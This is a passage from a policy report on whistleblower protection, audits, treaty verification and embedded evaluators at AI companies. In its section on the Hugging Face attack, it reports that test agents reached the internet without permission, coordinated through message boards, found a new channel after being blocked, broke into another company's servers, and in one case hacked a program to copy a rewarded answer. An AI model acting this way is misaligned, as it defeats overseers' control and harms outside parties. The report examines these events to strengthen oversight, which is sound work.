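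The case also offers some support for the idea that companies can fix problems internally. OpenAI dropped the launch, at least for now, after investors and outside advisers objected, without any authority ordering it to. But investors can sell their shares and outside advisers have other jobs, so both can object more safely than an employee can. Employees saw OpenAI dismiss an executive who had objected early, and they could not be sure that her objection played no part. Some of them may be slower to object to the next product, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissal is true.

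### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within about a day, more than 100 million people had seen his posts.

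Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower in its headline. Under this report's definition, he is mainly a public dissenter, because he described incentives and beliefs but did not reveal a hidden test result or a broken promise. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models.

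The most specific thing he said about Anthropic's conduct was in its favour. Outsiders should give that some weight, because he was publicly criticising the company and had no obvious reason to flatter it. But they should not give it much, because he had worked there for only four months and one researcher sees a small part of what a company does.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which answers the common suspicion that AI staff exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weak evidence that he is right, because sincere people in the same laboratories have disagreed about the danger for years.

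He still owns OpenAI shares. Under OpenAI's old exit papers, a former employee could have lost such shares for criticism like this, so the 2024 scandal may have made it easier for people like him to speak.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press about Coxon's claims, according to Huamani. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but Coxon thinks the companies put beating their rivals first. To check which account is right, an outsider would need evidence of particular decisions, such as a launch that went ahead on schedule after the safety team had asked for a delay.

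Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, backed Coxon on X, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). He used his own name, whereas all the current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter in 2024 had withheld theirs. His post reveals no company secrets, so it fits the unwritten agreement that Achiam described and can't show how Anthropic would treat an employee who published an internal test result.

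Other researchers have left with even broader warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises (Global News, *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*). He also wrote that he was proud of his work there. An official following up on such a letter would not know what to ask the company for.

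Coxon's warning still had political effects. The Korea Times reported that it drew a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI staff, including from lawmakers who seldom take part in debates over AI. Timing probably explains some of that reaction, since AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer. The two senators who wrote to OpenAI that week asked about those incidents. Josh Hawley wanted details of the attack on Hugging Face, and Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate.

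### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete a test of their hacking skills.

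The public first heard about the attack from the victim. The table shows how the story came out. It draws on Axios, Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 May | OpenAI tests an unreleased model on tasks that should be impossible, and its agents begin leaving messages for one another | Forlini |
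| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Axios |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue | Axios |
| 4 July | OpenAI has an internal security incident and then stops the agents from posting messages, but they find another way | Forlini |
| 9 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's servers | Forlini |
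| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | Forlini, Willison |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents were the attackers | Willison |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility | Forlini |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from 11 July, when it dates the attack, to OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face. If the table is right, OpenAI worked out who had attacked Hugging Face only at the end of those ten days, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI hid what it knew, and no employee could have told Hugging Face sooner. This part of the timeline depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

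In the earlier escape, a team at OpenAI knew in late May that agents were reaching the open internet, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A report to an authority then would have left more time than the three weeks in the invented tester's case. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Whether better whistleblower protection would have helped depends on what those employees thought at the time. If they thought the escape was a minor fault in a test, they had no warning to give, and protection would have changed nothing. If one of them wanted to stop the test and a manager overruled her, protection might have mattered a great deal. Axios reports that on-call staff judged in June that the test did not need to stop, which sounds more like a misjudgement than a cover-up. But that detail comes from OpenAI's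 report, and the company has an interest in describing its mistakes as honest ones.

OpenAI's safety staff had, on paper, the protected anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, but none of these accounts mentions anyone using it. Protection for a report to the Attorney General was much less certain. In May, an employee could have shown that agents had reached the internet, but could hardly have shown that the danger was catastrophic as the law defines it. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who warned a government body before the attack, and conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

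OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the attack, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the decisions OpenAI made in May and June, so the public knows about those mainly from OpenAI itself.

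The employees who saw the escape in May are therefore informed insiders who could contradict OpenAI's account of what they reported, and to whom, if it were false or incomplete. They may have no reason to, since OpenAI has already admitted much that makes it look bad. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* cites OpenAI's admission that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer, and was rewarded for finishing the task. Only OpenAI could have told outsiders this, and it did so after an attack on another company forced it to investigate.

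A victim has some advantages over an employee as a source. Hugging Face had its own server records, did not depend on OpenAI for wages, and needed no whistleblower law to speak. But it could show only that someone had attacked it, and explaining why took evidence from inside OpenAI. Many dangers that worry AI staff also have no victim until it is too late. For example, a model that can help with a biological weapon leaves no trace on anyone's servers until someone uses it.

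Mandatory incident reports might have alerted an authority sooner, without any employee having to take a risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web notes that this duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says an internal research model carried out most of the attack. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the duty might still apply to its role. European whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of law, and an engineer in Europe who reported the escape of an internal model could not be sure that it was a breach.

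Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make developers publish their agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents then did. Traces would be better evidence than a witness's account on many questions, because they don't depend on memory or courage. But only an insider or an inspector could reveal that a company had left some out. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which can force a company to hand over documents, and 15 states have told it to preserve its records. An employee could make such an inquiry much more effective by telling officials which team noticed the escape in May.

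### What never becomes public

These cases are a biased sample. Suppose ten employees at AI companies each tell a manager that a published safety claim is wrong. In eight cases the company corrects the claim, and nobody outside hears about the complaint. One employee gets no answer and gives up. The tenth is fired and talks to a newspaper. Outsiders hear only about the tenth case, even though companies corrected the claim in eight.

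The bias can also make companies look better than they are. No public case exists when an employee accepts a settlement and agrees to say nothing, or is too afraid to report. The public also can't see confidential reports to an authority. California's Attorney General isn't due to give the Legislature a first summary until 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether safety staff have used SB 53.

The dismissals described here were at OpenAI and the resignations at Anthropic. Axios notes that researchers have also resigned from Google over safety, though after years of work there. A company with fewer public disputes is not necessarily safer. It may have fewer problems or settle them better, but its employees may also be more frightened, or journalists may pay it less attention.

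### The companies' own reporting channels

Outsiders could see some of these missing cases if companies published how often staff used their internal reporting channels and what happened next. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and then regular data on how many reports they received, how they handled them and whether staff faced retaliation for reporting.

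Of the six AI companies that AIWI looked at, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the scandal over its exit papers. The five that had not included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. None of the six had published data on outcomes. AIWI compared them with companies that publish their policies, such as Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML. It judged only how open the companies were, so a company without a published policy might still have had a good one.

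There seems to be little reason to keep such a policy secret. It explains who receives a report, who investigates and what protection the reporter has, none of which helps a competitor train a model. Outcome data are a little more sensitive. If a company with 40 safety staff published the details of its only report that year, colleagues might guess who had made it. Grouping data from several years would reduce that risk.

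Anthropic has since released its policy and promised data on outcomes, so at least two of the six now publish a policy. SB 53 does not require a large developer to tell the public how many reports its internal channel receives.

Companies can also claim to have a reporting channel that their staff don't trust. AIWI interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers and found that many did not know, understand or trust the systems for reporting concerns. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked, and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. These interviews are the closest thing to a survey in this area. They show that some insiders doubt the channels but not how many, because AIWI gave no sample size or response rate with them, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may distrust their employer more than most.

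The comment about subtle consequences points to a weakness in any written policy. It is fairly easy to check whether a company kept a promise not to dismiss the tester, but much harder to prove that a manager left her out of the next launch meeting or moved her to a duller project because of her report. AIWI has warned that some companies move the person who complained instead of the person responsible. Outcome data could reveal this if a company recorded where each whistleblower was working a year later, and how their pay and responsibilities had changed compared with their colleagues'.

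A policy should also specify who reads reports about the company's leaders. Aschenbrenner took his memo to the board and says executives punished him for it. An anonymous hotline would not have helped him much, because he had already shown the memo to colleagues and executives, who would have recognised it. He would have needed a rule that let him write to the board openly, and directors willing to enforce it against the chief executive.

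## Asking insiders directly: interviews, audits and treaty checks

Aschenbrenner and Coxon both spoke up on their own initiative. A whistleblower law makes speaking up safer, but an authority that relies on the law alone has to wait for someone to come forward. That person also has to know what the company has told others, including anything it told the state in confidence.

An authority could instead approach people like the tester in the invented case. An official could meet each member of her team in private, show them the sentence that says the model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and ask whether it is true. The tester would then know what the company had declared, and she wouldn't have to single herself out by making the first call. She would also have to lie to conceal the problem, rather than just stay silent, and some people who would never volunteer a company secret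 would hesitate to lie to an official.

She would still need legal protection, because an employee who expects to lose her job for an honest answer may give a vague one.

### A programme for checking a treaty

Baker and colleagues have worked out how this kind of questioning could operate between countries. Their working paper, which has not yet gone through peer review, considers how states such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. The agreement might, for example, require developers to test each new model for help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. The paper allows for a difficult opponent: a government that wants to cheat, watches its own engineers and can block or alter their messages. The whistleblower programme would work roughly like this:

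1. Inspectors secure a building near the developer's offices. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the government has tampered with, or who works in front of a camera, so employees come in person.
2. The developer regularly sends its relevant employees there, whether or not they have anything to report, and every visit lasts equally long.
3. Each employee reads what the developer has declared about their own work.
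4. The employee tells the inspectors whether the declaration is true, within limits that both sides have agreed.
5. If someone can independently confirm a reported violation, the employee may receive a reward.

The inspected country could cheat at the second step by leaving out people who know too much, or by sending impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look up employees' publications and social media, ask questions that someone in that job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Employees who do attend could also reveal that others are missing. Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chip-maker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. Inspectors could instead meet the most relevant staff, and other employees could report through anonymous internet tools if they are not under close surveillance.

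The third step has to let an employee check a secret without revealing it to the inspectors. A declaration might contain training code, or show how the developer divides its computing power between projects. The developer puts this material on a personal computer, and the employee reads it in a room with one representative of each side, seated where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors know that the employee has read the declaration, but they don't learn its contents. Hiding the screen from the developer's representative also makes it harder to intimidate the employee.

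The inspectors may also copy a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. They can compare it with the hash of the declaration the developer submitted for other checks. Without this comparison, the developer could show its staff an honest declaration and use a false one for the other checks.

At the fourth step, an employee may describe a violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence, but normally may not hand over models, data or code. Both sides also agree on what the inspectors may ask, and the developer can then ask its staff whether inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. But managers who are allowed to ask an employee what the inspectors wanted to know might also ask what she told them. The agreement should therefore let employees repeat the inspectors' questions but protect them from having to reveal their answers.

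Besides money, the incentives in the paper include training, public statements by political leaders that reporting is legitimate, and asylum. An engineer who exposes cheating by her own government and can't safely go home could value asylum more than any payment.

### Staff reports as one of six layers

This programme is one part of a larger system. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI computing power comply with the rules, and checking that there are no large undeclared uses. These tasks roughly correspond to correctness and completeness. They propose six "layers", each of which could perform both tasks if a country built it in full:

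- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips, to compare it with the declared work;
- sensors such as power meters, to estimate whether the chips did more work than the developer declared;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence activities, including spying.

Unlike whistleblower programmes, interviews can expose someone who is trying to hide a violation. If three engineers have agreed to say that a training run ended in March, one of them may get the details wrong when questioned. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors for this purpose, because they could be abused.

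The layers based on chips and sensors still need hardware and software that engineers have not built or tested under attack, and installing enough sensors could require making millions of devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents and depend less on new technology, so countries that signed a treaty next year would have to rely heavily on people. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

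They describe the six layers as largely independent, but whistleblower programmes and interviews seem less so, because both can fail for the same reason. If only a dozen carefully chosen people know about a secret training run, perhaps none will report it, and all will have practised for the interview. Using both therefore gives a country less than two full layers of protection against such a group.

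Staff reports are more clearly useful for protecting the technical checks. A country that wants to defeat these checks has to find or design a flaw in the chips, swap an altered design into a factory, or send someone to tamper with the chips in a data centre. Each method requires people who would then know about the cheating. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100–200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors might be able to offer most of them a private conversation.

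Brundage and colleagues describe a similar combination in their work on auditing. The highest of their four audit levels is meant to give "treaty-grade" confirmation, strong enough to verify cooperation between the United States and China. It combines hardware checks and tamper-evident records with surprise inspections, interviews at short notice, and rewards for insiders who reveal theft or unaccounted computing power. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would each check the company.

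In their design, insiders fill gaps in a system that consists mainly of technical records, but Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower programme could provide meaningful assurance on its own. Employees exposed only a small minority of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, so using insiders only to fill gaps looks safer, at least once the technical checks exist.

### Why inspectors should sometimes come without a report

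If all visits last the same time, an employer can't tell from their length who talked. But the employer can also watch what the inspectors do next. If they search a data centre the day after one engineer's appointment, the employer is likely to suspect her.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between a possible wrongdoer, a witness and an authority. The witness sees any wrongdoing and can send the authority a message it cannot verify. The authority then decides whether to intervene, and the wrongdoer can credibly threaten to punish the witness if it does. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that an authority whose actions follow the witness's messages too closely gives the wrongdoer information that helps him aim his threats.

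In the invented case, if the authority inspects only after a report, an inspection would prove that the tester had reported. The managers can therefore warn her that she will lose her job if inspectors arrive. If the threat works, no inspectors come and the managers never have to fire anybody.

Suppose 100 companies are in this position, each with one tester who knows a secret, and ten of the testers report. The authority inspects those ten companies and 30% of the other 90, which is 27 more. Managers at an inspected company know only that there is a 27% chance their tester reported, because reports prompted just ten of the 37 inspections. If all 37 companies carried out their threats, they would fire 27 people who had kept quiet. That would be expensive, and other employees would see that keeping quiet doesn't protect them from being fired.

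To provide this protection, the authority has to carry out 27 additional inspections, though some of them may uncover violations that nobody reported. An authority overseeing AI would need fewer additional inspections, because it could regularly visit all of the few frontier developers and look into any reports during those visits.

Delay is a harder problem. Federal inspectors reached Theranos within days of Erika Cheung's letter. She had already left the company, but if she had still worked there, such a quick response would easily have led managers to suspect her. Waiting for a routine quarterly visit might protect the AI tester's identity, but the release is only three weeks away and the authority might miss it. More frequent visits would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

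An authority that waits for several people to complain before it acts can also go wrong, according to *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, a preliminary draft by Pei and Strulovici (2020). In their model, witnesses fear retaliation, and the authority adds up accusations to judge whether someone probably committed at least one offence, without deciding which. If the punishment is severe, the reports become almost worthless as evidence and offences become frequent. This is partly because offenders act in ways that make it less likely that a person who has witnessed one offence is joined by other witnesses, so she has little reason to expect anyone to back her up.

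This is a reason to ask insiders about one declaration at a time. A single file can settle whether a model helped with a pathogen in a particular test, even if nobody else has complained about the company.

### Auditors who interview staff

A similar approach could work inside one country, with auditors asking the questions. Auditors would talk to staff at every audit level that Brundage and colleagues propose, and at higher levels they would talk to more people about more subjects. The cost figures are rough estimates.

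| Audit level | Whom the auditors interview | Approximate cost | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment |
| 3 | All relevant staff | Possibly several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
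| 4 | Staff at short notice, during unannounced inspections | Possibly several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

A second-level auditor would compare what the company's policy requires with what employees describe. If the policy lets the safety team stop a launch, the auditor can ask team members when they last did so. Such interviews complement a whistleblower law because they may reveal a weak process that no single employee considered serious enough to report.

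The law also helps auditors. Those at the first two levels assume the company is not actively deceiving them, and they may have no evidence to the contrary unless an employee provides it. The tester could tell them that the test file they received was incomplete.

Brundage and colleagues say the highest levels of assurance need safeguards against omission, including protected channels for employees. It would make sense to require these channels at the lower levels too, because they cost little compared with hardware checks, and an auditor who takes most of the company's statements on trust needs tips more than one who can examine everything. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A company that gave no good reason for keeping auditors from its biological testing team would then get a worse report.

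Interviews and internal files give auditors information that could help a competitor or a thief, so auditors may have to sign strict non-disclosure agreements, work on the company's premises or use devices that the company secures and monitors. These precautions protect model weights, but they can also expose sources, because a company that monitors an auditor's laptop can see which employees write to the auditor. Auditors should therefore have some way to speak with staff without the company observing them.

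### Illinois' annual audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that fails to get an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

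The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks and transparency. That part includes a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, similar to California's. A careful auditor should therefore check whether the sentence about biological weapons was true, even if no employee has complained. This improves on California's law, which leaves the Attorney General to learn of a lie from a whistleblower or some other source.

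The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough power, which is hard to judge from documents. An organization chart may show that the head of safety can delay a launch even though staff know she can't. The auditor can ask to interview staff, but the Act doesn't mention interviews and doesn't clearly oblige the company to grant them.

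The Act also leaves a gap in protection for employees who answer an auditor's questions. It protects safety staff who report to the kinds of recipient covered by SB 53 or to the state's emergency management agency, but it does not list auditors. The Act forbids retaliation against the tester if she tells the Attorney General about her file, but if she tells an auditor the same thing when asked, she may have to rely on another law. She could report to the Attorney General first, but few people would think of that before an interview. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list.

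Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, even from the version that officials ask to see. The company must describe and justify what it removes from the published report, but a reader can't check whether a missing page really contained trade secrets. An employee who knows what was on that page can help verify the audit by telling the Attorney General, with the Act's protection, if the redaction hid a danger or a violation.

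According to National Law Review, many of the Act's main duties begin only in 2028. Until then, outsiders have to rely on arrangements that the companies accept voluntarily.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" would follow a model as it is developed, whereas earlier testers usually saw a nearly finished product.

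Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier. Apollo's business is testing models, and it wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the known timeline supports the argument, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack. An evaluator who worked beside them could have asked why the test was continuing and told someone outside the team.

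Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October by giving the testing organisation METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

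Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but may also publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. If SecureBio found that the chapter was misleading, Anthropic could refuse to let it say so. SecureBio's silence is therefore much weaker evidence than METR's that a report is sound.

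On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, for what it describes as a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he concludes the agreements do not give the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, which leading developers had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to something stronger.

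### What evaluators and whistleblowers can do for each other

Embedded evaluators increase the number of informed insiders. METR's six people at Anthropic may learn things that would contradict a false statement, and their reasons to speak or stay silent differ from those of the staff around them. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, so a launch that would make employees richer should not do the same for METR.

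Employees can also talk to evaluators more easily than to a government. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who would never call the Attorney General might mention to a METR researcher that a test had gone badly, and METR would understand the result faster than most officials would.

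SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators, even when employees are encouraged to make them. If a manager punished an employee for what she told METR, she would have to rely mainly on the company's goodwill. If her concern is serious, METR might do best to tell her how to report it to the Attorney General. METR could then investigate the same subject without naming her as the reason.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. How METR chose interviewees would matter as much as privacy, because if it met only with worried employees, colleagues would soon know who they were. METR could instead give every member of a testing team half an hour, show them the draft of the company's public claim, and ask what was wrong or missing. This resembles the treaty programme, except that the evaluators already have a room in the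 building. METR would also have to hold the interviews routinely, so that a new round didn't reveal that someone had complained.

The evaluators' independence remains in doubt, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators get access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to depend on that money, but a harsh report could harm a business it wants to expand. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

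METR has less to gain commercially, but it needs access to do its work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas METR's arrangement with Anthropic is voluntary. Gitau and colleagues want a law that protects evaluators from losing access for reporting honestly, which would make the comparison more accurate.

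Companies have to trust evaluators as well. Reuters reported earlier in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method may give a company its lead and also make its models harder to monitor.

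Managers who don't trust an evaluator can also hold important meetings without the evaluator, just as Achiam predicted they would exclude whistleblowers. An evaluator may not notice a meeting that never appeared on the calendar, but the employees who attended will know about it, and they need a protected way to tell someone.
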